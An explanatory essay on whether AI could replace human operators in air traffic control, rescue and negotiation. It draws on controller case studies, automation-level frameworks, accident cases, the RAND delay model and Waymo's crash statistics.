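# Can AI replace human operators in high-stakes control, rescue and negotiation?

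## What operators do and what replacing them means

An operator is someone who holds authority over a dangerous situation and acts on it in real time. An air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart. An emergency call-taker decides what help to send and guides the caller until it arrives. A crisis negotiator tries to talk an armed man out of a building. Software has done parts of this work for decades. Engineers, regulators and operators disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) can or should do the rest, partly because they mean different things by "replace".

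### One morning in sector 45

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs about twenty en route centres, which handle most American flights between airports. Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, and two people usually work a busy sector. The radar controller talks to the pilots and is responsible for the sector, while the radar associate reads flight plans, looks for upcoming conflicts between aircraft and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. Controllers work turns of about two hours, with half-hour breaks in between, and take about two and a half years to qualify fully, according to the FAA's *Jacksonville Air Route Traffic Control Center*. At the start of each turn, the outgoing controller gives a spoken briefing that covers the weather and any training in progress, according to AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard*.

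*We Guide You Home*, an account by the controllers' union NATCA of its 2025 safety awards, describes an emergency that Jade Hetes handled at Albuquerque Center. Hetes was working the radar position for sector 45 on a Monday morning in March, and traffic was building but not yet heavy. The pilot of a light aircraft bound for Belen, New Mexico, asked for flight following, a service in which the controller monitors an aircraft flying by sight. Hetes identified the aircraft on radar. Five minutes later the pilot called mayday, reporting a rough engine, high oil pressure and something else that the radio garbled. She was at 9,100 feet and meant to land in a field.

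Hetes offered the pilot the airport at Winslow, 15 miles away, or a return to Flagstaff. Then the aircraft disappeared from radar. Hetes asked the pilot for her altitude, which was 8,100 feet, warned her that the minimum for instrument flight in that area was 8,000, and asked for her heading. The aircraft reappeared on radar at 7,700 feet. Hetes offered Flagstaff again, but the pilot said she would not make it. With oil now on the windscreen, the pilot tried for Interstate 40, about three miles south, but could not reach it either. She came down in a field two miles north of the highway, unhurt.

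Hetes monitored the aircraft without steering it, and when the radar failed she got the same facts by asking. She worked out where the aircraft could get to from its altitude with a malfunctioning engine, decided what to suggest and in what order, told the pilot, and brought in a nearby aircraft to help. Other entries from the same awards show more of the authority controllers have. At Chicago Center on 14 February 2025, Trenton Henison and a trainee, Robert Hatley, were handling an aircraft that was not responding and had drifted above its assigned altitude. They arranged with surrounding sectors to keep a block of airspace clear around it. When the pilot finally answered, confused, Henison suspected a lack of oxygen, told him to descend, and declared an emergency on his behalf. NATCA picks these cases because they ended well, so they are good evidence of what the job involves but not of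 how often controllers get it right.

*Cognitive Task Analyses of Air Traffic Management (ATM) Workforce* (2025) gives a less selective account. Hall, Grigg and colleagues observed about 60 hours of work at three centres and divided the two radar positions into 368 tasks. They found that much of the mental load comes from gathering scraps of information from many sources to maintain what controllers call "the picture". One of the first tasks is deciding whether to accept responsibility for the position, and a controller who accepts it is accountable for what happens in the sector until the next briefing.

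### Control, rescue and negotiation

Air traffic control is used here as the example of control work, which also includes running power grids and reactors. In control, rescue and negotiation alike, the operator has little time, knows only some of the facts, and cannot undo a fatal mistake. The three are otherwise quite different problems.

In control, operators act on a physical system. An aircraft obeys known dynamics, instruments measure most of its state, and engineers can simulate it well enough to train people. But it keeps moving while the operator decides what to do. An airliner at cruise covers roughly eight nautical miles a minute, so two flying head-on at the same height would close the standard five-mile separation in under twenty seconds.

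Rescuers also face situations that nobody has described in advance. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) use a classification of team tasks from psychology. Two of its categories fit rescue closely: ill-defined problem-solving, where no correct answer exists beforehand, and psychomotor action, which is skilled physical work. They point out that two disaster-response teams can look alike but do different jobs, because one pulls victims out and the other only allocates rescue attempts. Operators may also have to improvise to find out what is happening. In June 2024, a lost pilot was flying too low for Denver Center's radar, so the controller, Jonathan Rossell, asked the crew of a passing jet to descend and look for him.

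Negotiation, in the same classification, means that parties in conflict seek agreement through social interaction. This excludes joint work towards a shared goal. Hetes's exchange with the pilot doesn't count, because both women wanted the same landing even though the pilot turned down one suggestion after another. No equations of motion describe a hostage-taker, who may lie, test the negotiator, or change his mind because of how someone phrased a sentence.

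Real jobs mix these. The morning in sector 45 went from control to rescue in five minutes, without a change of staff.

### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual division of operators' work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each function to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, and a high degree in one does not require a high degree in the next.

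Automation can be uneven even within a routine handoff, with software gathering most of the information and people doing nearly everything else. AVweb's *Air Route Traffic Control*, written by a former controller, gives the example of an airliner that climbs out of Amarillo, Texas, in Albuquerque's airspace and will enter Fort Worth's while still climbing. The computer tracks the airliner and makes its label flash on both controllers' screens. The Fort Worth controller sees other traffic in the way at 26,000 feet and calls the Albuquerque controller to ask that the climb stop at 25,000. The Albuquerque controller instructs the pilot, and once the new altitude appears in the label, the Fort Worth controller accepts the aircraft.

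| Function | What the controller does | What software does en route today |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Scans radar, weather and flight data; listens to pilots; asks when the display is incomplete | Combines radar and satellite data into one display |
| Analysing it | Projects each aircraft's path; spots conflicts | Predicts paths and conflicts; raises alerts |
| Selecting a decision | Compares and ranks possible instructions; accepts or refuses a handoff | Little over land; suggests altitudes over the ocean |
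| Carrying it out | Gives the instruction; checks the pilot's readback and the aircraft's response | Passes handoffs electronically; sends some clearances as text |

The software is strongest at analysis. The FAA's *Decision Support Tools* describes a tool that uses flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and radar tracks to predict which aircraft will come too close to each other. The controller must then evaluate the alert and act on it. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in operation anywhere automates the controller's decisions. At least one existing tool does suggest what to do, so the paper's claim that none do is slightly too strong. Hall and colleagues watched oceanic controllers in Oakland search for other altitudes when they did not like the ones their software had suggested.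 The same oceanic system can send a revised route to the cockpit by data link once the controller has entered it, so carrying out a decision is partly automatic there, but a person still makes it.

The scheme describes a division of labour well, but it is less clear that it predicts how well a given division will work. Jamieson and Skraaning, who draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, report that human factors models of this sort have been of little use in predicting performance. The four functions also don't include accountability for the result, which is one reason automating all four would still leave part of the operator's job undone.

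### Assistant, supervised autonomy, replacement

The three ways to use AI in an operator's job differ in who makes the decisions and who is expected to catch mistakes. As an assistant, the system informs or advises, and a person makes each consequential decision. Under supervised autonomy, the system decides and acts while a person watches and can step in. Under replacement, the system decides and acts, and nobody relies on a person to catch its errors in time.

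Assistance, supervised autonomy and replacement differ in what happens if the person at the desk does nothing. With an assistant, no instructions go out. Under supervised autonomy, instructions still go out, but no one corrects errors. Under replacement, the operation runs as designed.

An older scale, which Sheridan devised with William Verplank in 1978, has ten steps and shows how gradually control can pass from a person to a computer. Near the bottom, the computer lists options. Further up, it proposes one and waits for approval. Higher still, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, and at the top it acts and ignores the person. If the veto period is shorter than a person needs to understand the situation, the system has in practice replaced the operator, however it is officially described.

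The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a similar scale for AI in aviation. Level 1 systems enhance what people can do, and Level 2 systems make decisions automatically under human oversight. Level 3, which EASA calls "advanced automation", includes operations where the human user is remote or absent. This level only partly matches replacement, because a remote person may still have to catch errors.

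Headlines seldom distinguish between degrees of automation. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* has a title about replacement, but it describes an assistant called Aimee, which the British air traffic company NATS was testing at Heathrow. Aimee monitors the airfield through cameras and alerts a controller to possible conflicts. The article does raise the possibility of Aimee "someday" making the decisions itself.

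Job titles are a poor guide to what a system would replace, since "controller" covers both people working a sector and many different tasks. A system can replace a single task. In a routine handoff, for example, a flashing label and a keystroke replace a phone call. A system could also replace a shift. Late at night one controller often runs several combined sectors, and a machine might be able to handle those quiet hours long before it could handle the morning rush. Or it could replace the whole role, including responding to maydays and taking responsibility for the sector. Software that took over all of the radar associate's work might halve a sector's staff and still leave an operator in charge.

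Test results need the same care. NATS grades its trainees on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication, and personal qualities such as resilience after mistakes. When Carvell and colleagues adapted the course for AI systems, they left out communication and personal qualities, and the systems send instructions through a software interface instead of speaking on the radio. A perfect mark would show that a system had mastered much of the role, but not the part that Hetes's pilot needed most.

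### Four kinds of system

"AI" covers machinery of very different sorts, and evidence about one sort often says little about another.

A rule-based program follows instructions that people wrote down. Project Bluebird, the British research programme behind Carvell's tests, built a prototype called Hawk, a decision tree based on long interviews with controllers. One set of rules keeps aircraft safely apart, and a second is meant to shorten their routes and get them to cruising height sooner. Engineers can read such a program line by line, but it is weak in situations that no rule covers.

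An optimiser searches for the plan that scores best on a stated measure. Falcon, from the same project, represents each aircraft's route as a sequence of waypoints and heights. It repeatedly varies these and keeps the changes that score better on safety, efficiency and reaching the agreed exit from the sector. The quality of the plan is limited by the measure and by the model of how aircraft fly.

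A learned controller gets its behaviour from data or from practice. In reinforcement learning, the most common method, a neural network tries actions in a simulator, receives a score, and adjusts until its scores rise. Because the network learns its behaviour this way, it can find strategies that no expert would have written down, but nobody can tell what it will do just by inspecting it.

A language-model agent is built on a neural network trained to predict text, using an enormous number of examples. Developers connect the network to tools so that it can send commands to other programs as well as write sentences. The agent is the most general of the four and the only one that can hold an open-ended conversation, which makes it the natural candidate for emergency calls and negotiation.

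In its *Automation roadmap*, the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership modernising European air traffic management, expects simple tasks to be highly automated without AI and complex ones to need it. People would keep the tasks that are too complex for either approach, but they would have less routine work to practise on. Any plan for supervised automation has to address this problem.

### Limits, and what happens outside them

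Under every proposal, a system may act only within its operating domain, a stated set of conditions (place, weather, traffic, type of case). EASA calls this the "operational design domain". In tests of Hawk and Falcon, the domain is a simulation of training exercises set in a fictional sector called Medway.

A fallback is the person, simpler controller or safe stop that takes over when a system fails or leaves its domain. Which of these is available depends on the work. A car can pull over, but an airliner cannot stop in mid-air, and a negotiator who falls silent still sends a message. Human air traffic controllers have fallbacks too. NATS teaches its trainees to arrange traffic so that aircraft will stay separated even if they receive no further instructions. According to AVweb, when a fire shut down Chicago Center, controllers at the Indianapolis, Minneapolis and Kansas City centres extended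 their screens over its airspace and handled the traffic. That worked because the neighbouring centres had people who could already do the job. An industry that had replaced its operators would have fewer such people each year.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. It can happen without anyone deciding to use the system outside its operating domain. For example, space launches now close off airspace over Florida, and Hall and colleagues found that no published job analysis covered the work this creates for air traffic control centres. They watched a traffic coordinator at Miami Center type in the hazard areas from a printout and then follow the launch live on YouTube. Staff there had worked out how to handle launches before anyone documented the work, but a system built faithfully from the older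 job analyses would not have covered it.

### Three views

People hold three broad positions on replacing human operators with AI. Some would keep AI as an assistant and leave every consequential decision with a person. Others would replace the operator wherever a machine does the job more safely, because they think more people die when a worse decision-maker stays in charge. A third group would automate fully, with no one on watch, but only inside a fixed operating domain and with a fallback that works. They disagree partly about facts, such as how well AI does this work today, whether anyone can show that it is reliable before relying on it, and whether more data and larger models will remove the remaining failures. They also disagree about whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone, which matters because it is hard to justify keeping a supervisor who adds nothing.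 Finally, they disagree about who should answer for a death when no operator made the decision, and better performance alone would not settle that.

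## The case for keeping AI as an assistant

People who would keep AI as an assistant often support using it widely in the control room, but not putting it in charge. They argue that machines do worst in unfamiliar situations, when mistakes do the most harm. They also argue that operators prevent many accidents that are never counted, so the statistics overstate how many lives replacing them would save.

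### Skill, rule, knowledge, expertise

Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, came to the subject as a US Navy pilot. She told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that in the three years she flew F-18 fighters, an average of one person a month died, always because of problems between people and machines.

*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) extends a scheme that Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. It divides the reasoning that dangerous work requires into four levels, with uncertainty increasing at each level, and illustrates them with examples from driving. The lowest level, skill, covers actions that practice has made automatic, such as staying between the lane lines. At the second level, rule, the driver recognises a situation and follows a learned procedure, such as slowing down and halting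 at a stop sign. The third level, knowledge, is needed when information is missing. If leaves cover half the sign, the driver uses a mental model built up over years to work out what it is, and then applies the rule. At the highest level, expertise, the driver has to use judgement because no rule settles the matter, as at a junction where several signs contradict each other.

The mayday in sector 45 involved the same four levels. Reading an altitude off the radar label took skill, and applying the 8,000-foot minimum meant following a rule. Working out which airports the plane might reach with a failing engine took knowledge. Deciding what to suggest to a frightened pilot after radar contact was lost took something closer to expertise.

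Cummings argues that machines struggle near the top because they reason in only one direction. A car's learned vision system works from the bottom up, finding edges in an image and matching them to patterns learned from thousands of labelled examples. People also reason from the top down, using what they expect to see to fill in what they can't. When snow covers part of a lane line, the edges stop matching the learned pattern, but a driver pictures the line anyway. Cummings also describes a 2017 collision in Las Vegas in which a lorry driver backed up slowly to make room for a turn, expecting the vehicle behind to do the same. That vehicle was a driverless shuttle, which had no rule for this and could not reverse. She concluded that AI that assists people in dangerous work was "well within reach", while replacing them was "exponential in difficulty".

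Part of this is out of date. Cummings's evidence concerned learned vision systems of the 2010s, and she wrote that the two main approaches to AI could not approximate top-down reasoning, even combined. General-purpose models in 2026 can recognise a stop sign behind leaves, explain what a reversing lorry driver probably expects, and draw up plans for problems that have no set procedure, so the upper levels of reasoning are no longer out of reach. Her narrower claim, that machine learning weakens as uncertainty grows, could still be true of a system that handles most uncertain cases well.

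Her own objection has shifted accordingly. In the 2026 interview she complains that large language models are unpredictable because they give different answers to the same question, and that people in medicine, transport and defence underestimate how often the answers will be wrong. She would keep such models away from weapons and nuclear reactors. The varying answers are the weaker part of her complaint. They arise because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then usually picks among the words at random. Developers can largely switch off this random choice. The model then repeats its answers, but that doesn't help anyone predict which ones will be wrong.

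*Assured autonomy* (2025) makes a related point about scheduling and other operational work. A language model produces a plausible continuation of its prompt, but a safe plan must satisfy hard constraints at every moment. A plan for a sector could read well and still put two aircraft in the same place halfway through. This objection is harder to answer with a demonstration, which shows what a system can do but gives little evidence of how often it fails.

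Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, base the choice between automation and human control on the kind of uncertainty involved. Software can learn from records how electricity demand varies, but it has no records of a cascade that has never happened, in which, for example, a power failure disables the communications that engineers need to restore power. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for balancing a grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow. They want a person to approve high-consequence decisions, such as how to restore service after a failure, and people in command during a crisis. They acknowledge that stress and too much information make people's decisions worse in such crises. Their case for human command therefore depends on people being better at interpreting context and weighing values, which they support with earlier literature rather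 than a trial.

### The accidents that did not happen

In the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald saw that Allied aircraft needed armour where the returning planes had no bullet holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back. Analysts had plotted the holes on the returning planes, and the first idea was to add armour where they clustered.

In the NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues say they think aviation's data has a gap because investigators study flights that went wrong. Analysts find human error in up to 80% of accidents, and planners have used that figure to argue for reducing or eliminating the operator's role. But nobody files a report when a pilot notices that the aircraft is coming in too fast and resets the speed before it breaks the limit at 1,000 feet. The NASA team found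 a flight like that by searching recorded flight data. Operators told the researchers that such actions go unreported because colleagues expect them to adapt to routine disturbances.

Resilience engineering, a school of safety research that Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson helped to found in the 2000s, treats day-to-day variation in how operators work as a source of safety as well as error. The standard account is *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a 2013 white paper from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. It argues that things go right because people adjust their work to conditions that the procedures don't cover, while safety managers assume that things go right because people follow procedures. If an activity fails once in 10,000 times, these managers study the failure and ignore the 9,999 successes.

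ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) tries to put a number on this. ALPA is a pilots' union. It takes from cockpit observations that pilots manage a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, and from worldwide jet data for 2007 to 2016 that there were about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. It concludes that pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. The calculation works if human error plays a part in 80% of accidents:

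629,000 × 0.20 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 157,000

ALPA treats this figure as a count of times that pilots kept a flight safe. That is too generous, because many malfunctions are minor and would have harmed nobody. The figure is more useful as a target for a machine. Suppose a system replaced the pilots, eliminated every accident involving human error and added no errors of its own on ordinary flights. It would still have to handle the malfunctions, and if more than one in 157,000 of them led to an accident that pilots would have avoided, total accidents would go up.

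The 80% figure alone is therefore not enough to estimate how many lives replacement would save. That depends on the number of accidents that operators cause and the machine would avoid, minus those that operators prevent and the machine would not, minus any new ones that the machine causes. Accident reports help estimate only the first number. The second could be small, and the records also have the opposite gap, since few people write up cases where an automatic system prevented an operator's mistake from causing an accident.

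Independent research supports the idea that operators are good at recovery. Werner's *Can AI be relied upon to run mission-critical systems* reports an argument by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who draws on studies by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley. The studies found that air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators were highly reliable even in high-risk situations. Dietterich attributes this to a "preoccupation with failure", meaning that these teams investigate every anomaly and near miss as a symptom of something that could go badly wrong. In his view, AI systems were good at combining data from many sources but worse at noticing anomalies, explaining them and improvising. The article is undated, and its judgement about AI is the part most likely to be out of date.

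### Three cases of improvisation

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart minutes after the aircraft left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. Fragments damaged wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics in the wing. The aircraft's rule-based monitoring software issued dozens of warnings, many with a checklist attached. Cummings told Physics Today that the cockpit sounded like "a Las Vegas showroom" because nobody had coordinated the alarms. The crew worked through the checklists for most of an hour but did not follow all of them. When the software called for moving fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, the pilots left the fuel where it was because they doubted that the fuel system was intact. They landed back in Singapore, and nobody was hurt.

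A program that carried out each checklist as it appeared would have sent fuel through a damaged system. A language-model agent might have done better, since it can consider all the warnings together and reason about leaks. This would be hard to test fairly, because the flight is famous and the public text used to train such models probably includes accounts of it.

United Airlines flight 232 is a clear example of human operators going beyond procedure. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 flying from Denver to Chicago disintegrated and disabled all three hydraulic systems, and with them the rudder, elevators and ailerons. The manufacturer had thought losing all three systems practically impossible, so there was no checklist for it. The crew found that they could steer roughly by giving one wing engine more power than the other. Dennis Fitch, an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger,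 came forward to work the throttles. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

The autopilot of the time relied on the same disabled control surfaces, so it would have been useless. But NASA engineers later wrote a program that controls an aircraft with engine thrust alone, and in August 1995 a test pilot used it to safely land an MD-11, the DC-10's successor. Conventional software could therefore do the flying, and more smoothly than the crew had, but in 1989 it could not have come up with the idea of using the engines this way.

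The third case is a decision not to act. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. A program that passed on what the satellites reported would have failed, but one that waited for radar to confirm a launch would have reached Petrov's answer. He later said he was far from certain, and if the missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have deprived his country of its warning time.

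All three cases are famous because of how they ended, but similar cases have ended in disaster. In August 1985 a Japan Air Lines Boeing 747 lost its hydraulics, and its crew also tried to steer with the engines. They kept it in the air for about half an hour before it hit a mountain, killing 520 people. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The two successful flights also had unusual help, with five pilots in the Qantas cockpit and Fitch aboard the United flight.

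The cases show that operators sometimes solve problems no designer foresaw, but not how often. They also don't show how much of the ordinary work people need to do. An airline could automate every routine flight and still want a pilot like Fitch on board. Supporters of the assistant view can answer that such a pilot would be short of practice and might not be paying attention when an alarm sounded. Cummings has some evidence about attention, but it only partly supports this answer. In a four-hour simulated drive, people's brain activity fell on average after about 20 minutes, even when they were driving themselves.

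### Who holds the view in 2026

The US government's position is that AI should assist air traffic controllers, not replace them. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told an industry dinner in September 2026 that AI would provide information to controllers and would come as "a slow roll into the airspace", according to Ryan (2026), in *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers*. In the spring, a month after a deadly collision at LaGuardia Airport, he answered "hell no" when asked whether AI would replace controllers and manage the airspace, as CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers* reports. He said that controllers make mistakes and that this is why he wants to give them better tools, including scheduling software of the kind covered by a June 2026 contract in the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). An FAA spokesperson told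 Fortune (2026) that AI was "not a surrogate for human expertise".

Much of the aviation industry agrees that AI should remain an assistant. Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Forum 2026 Report* (2026) lists human oversight, good data and testing in real operations among the conditions for bringing AI into aviation safely. Pilots' organisations quoted in African Pilot (2026) warn that attackers can poison a model's training data or manipulate its inputs, and that even a sound system can create risk if operators don't check its output properly. In the headline of Higgins's *Air traffic control isn't the place for AI, aviation CEO says* (2025), a chief executive says we should "never really give the full reins to a computer".

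Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State, argues that engineers build automation that "grabs the controls" and leaves people as passive overseers, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). She wants people and machines to depend on each other and share responsibility. She objects to supervised autonomy as engineers now build it, but her approach would allow a machine to do more than advise.

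### A stage or a limit

The best reply to these arguments is that AI may only need to be an assistant for now. According to Ryan's report, AI's *initial* use in American control centres will be to inform controllers. Scientific American suggests that Britain's aviation regulator could let Aimee do more at Heathrow once someone has proved it safe. If trust grows with evidence, using AI as an assistant is also a way to collect that evidence, because engineers can spend years comparing its recommendations with what controllers did.

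Some supporters also stand to benefit from keeping AI as an assistant. ALPA's members would lose their jobs if software replaced pilots, and a company whose product only advises can blame the person who made the decision when something goes wrong. Their figures therefore need checking, and ALPA's claim about how often pilots keep flights safe is overstated. But their interests don't discredit the gap in the accident data, because NASA's researchers found it and had no cockpit jobs to protect.

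Supporters differ in whether anything would change their minds. "Hell no" includes no test that a system could pass, but Cummings proposed one in 2021, using NASA's nine-level scale of technological readiness. At level 6 a prototype works in a relevant environment, and at level 7 it works in a realistic one, which for cars means rain, snow, low sun and faded road markings. She put driverless cars at level 6 and wanted companies to prove that a system had reached level 7 for the conditions in which it would operate before it was deployed. She also warned against demanding perfection, and thought slow shuttles on protected routes might be worth having despite their flaws.

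## The case for replacing operators, and the record of driverless taxis

Supporters of replacement can agree that operators prevent accidents and that nobody counts the ones they prevent. They still argue that a machine should take over wherever total deaths would fall, even if some people die in accidents that a human would have avoided. Driverless taxis are the best test so far because they carry the public with nobody at the wheel, on streets where millions of people also drive.

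### Fatigue, reaction time and shared lessons

Air traffic controllers need regular breaks and years of training, whereas software doesn't tire and a company can copy it in minutes. Software can also react sooner. A surprised driver often takes more than a second to start braking, and a car going 30 miles an hour travels 44 feet a second.

People also vary, and the same driver may be careful in the morning and drunk at night. Eric Teoh studies crashes at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), he notes that driverless taxis don't get distracted or drunk and, to the institute's knowledge, don't speed. A driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving, but engineers can correct a software fault in every car in a fleet.

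If machines really are safer, waiting for them to become perfect costs lives. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected these vehicles to be "flawless" while accepting the human record. The cost of a year's delay is roughly the number of deaths at present, times the share of the work that machines would do, times the fraction of deaths they would prevent. About 39,300 people died on American roads in 2024. If machines did a tenth of the driving with half the human death rate, they would save:

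39,300 × 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 2,000 lives a year

### The RAND model

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines how delaying automated cars would affect road deaths. Its model estimates annual deaths with and without the cars. The estimates depend on how safe the cars are when they go on sale, how fast they improve, how quickly they replace ordinary cars, and how much people drive. Kalra and Groves ran the model for 500 combinations of assumptions.

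RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020 and become about 90% safer by 2035. After 40 years they account for 80% of the miles Americans drive, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, and the cars reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

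The cars do little good at first, since cars that are 10% safer and do a tenth of the driving cut deaths by only 1%. But by 2040, people under the permissive policy have been replacing their old cars for 20 years, so safer cars already do a much larger share of the driving. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run under every combination of assumptions, and in the short run under most of them.

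Kalra and Groves also assumed that automated cars improve mainly by driving more miles, so that selling them widely makes them safer sooner. The history of Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi company, doesn't fit this assumption very well. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, and had cut injury crashes by about 80% before its fleet grew past a few thousand cars. A company can evidently make large gains with a small fleet, test drivers and simulation. This weakens the case for tolerating cars that are barely better than human drivers, but not the case for spreading much safer cars quickly, since Waymo's four million miles a week in early 2026 made up less than 0.01% of American driving.

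Russ Martin, also of the state officials' association, called the model "deeply speculative" in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017), because nobody agreed on how to compare automated cars with human drivers. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could stop the industry, and put the right threshold somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and said this had not influenced the work.

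### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and laser sensors, and largely machine-learned software predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path. No human watches the road, so the system replaces the driver, but only within an operating domain limited to certain cities, roads and weather.

According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company's researchers estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, using police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and they add the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. On this basis, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with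 any reported injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

The last figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. Given chance variation, a count of three is consistent with a true average anywhere from under one to nearly nine, so if the benchmark is exact, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%.

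Comparing crashes per mile avoids the gap in aviation's accident data. When a driver's skill prevents a crash, the trip adds miles to the human record but no crash, so the human rate already reflects the accidents that people avoided. The driverless rate includes any new kinds of crash that the machine causes.

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison covers fewer miles, 56.7 million up to January 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo did not have a significantly higher crash rate than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

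The best outside check comes from *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). They read the description of each crash in the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Companies had to report even a scrape, while people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers counted only crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes in 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

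The table shows Waymo's own count of injury crashes to June 2026 alongside the IIHS result for all crashes serious enough to report. A ratio of 1 means Waymo's cars crashed as often per mile as human drivers did, and 0.3 means they crashed 70% less often.

| Type of crash | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | IIHS ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing or turning at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
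| One vehicle runs into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) |
| Sideswipe | 68 | 12 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |
| All crashes | about 1,020 | about 180 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |

The categories don't match exactly. IIHS, for instance, classified angle crashes by how the vehicles met, regardless of location. The IIHS figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists come from a total of five crashes, so their intervals are too wide to support a conclusion. Waymo's larger count shows a clear reduction for all three groups.

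Waymo's cars improve on human drivers most in crashes that people cause through inattention, speed or misjudgement, such as pulling out in front of someone or running off the road. They improve least in crashes where another driver runs into them. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead in two crashes and were hit from behind in 13. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. This finding does not support the worry that driverless cars cause such crashes by braking too abruptly.

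### Whether the miles are enough to count deaths

Kalra and Paddock warned in *Driving to Safety* that test drives alone could not show in advance how often automated cars kill people. Waymo's taxis have now driven hundreds of millions of miles, but the company still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, saying the mileage is too small.

A rough calculation supports Waymo's caution. In the places that IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but average drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, average drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's cars would have to be involved in no more than one over that distance to rule out human-level performance with the usual 95% confidence.

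With numbers this small, a driverless taxi's involvement in a fatal crash is also weak evidence that it was at fault. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco junction, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The sharp fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but nobody has yet measured a reduction in deaths directly.

### How remote assistance works

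Waymo's cars sometimes get help from people, which has led critics to ask whether the company has really replaced the driver. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a remote agent, who sees the car's camera feeds. The agent may answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software checks the suggestion, then follows or rejects it, and it steers and brakes throughout. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* reports that agents do not monitor the cars between requests, and that the software resolves most requests itself before anyone replies.

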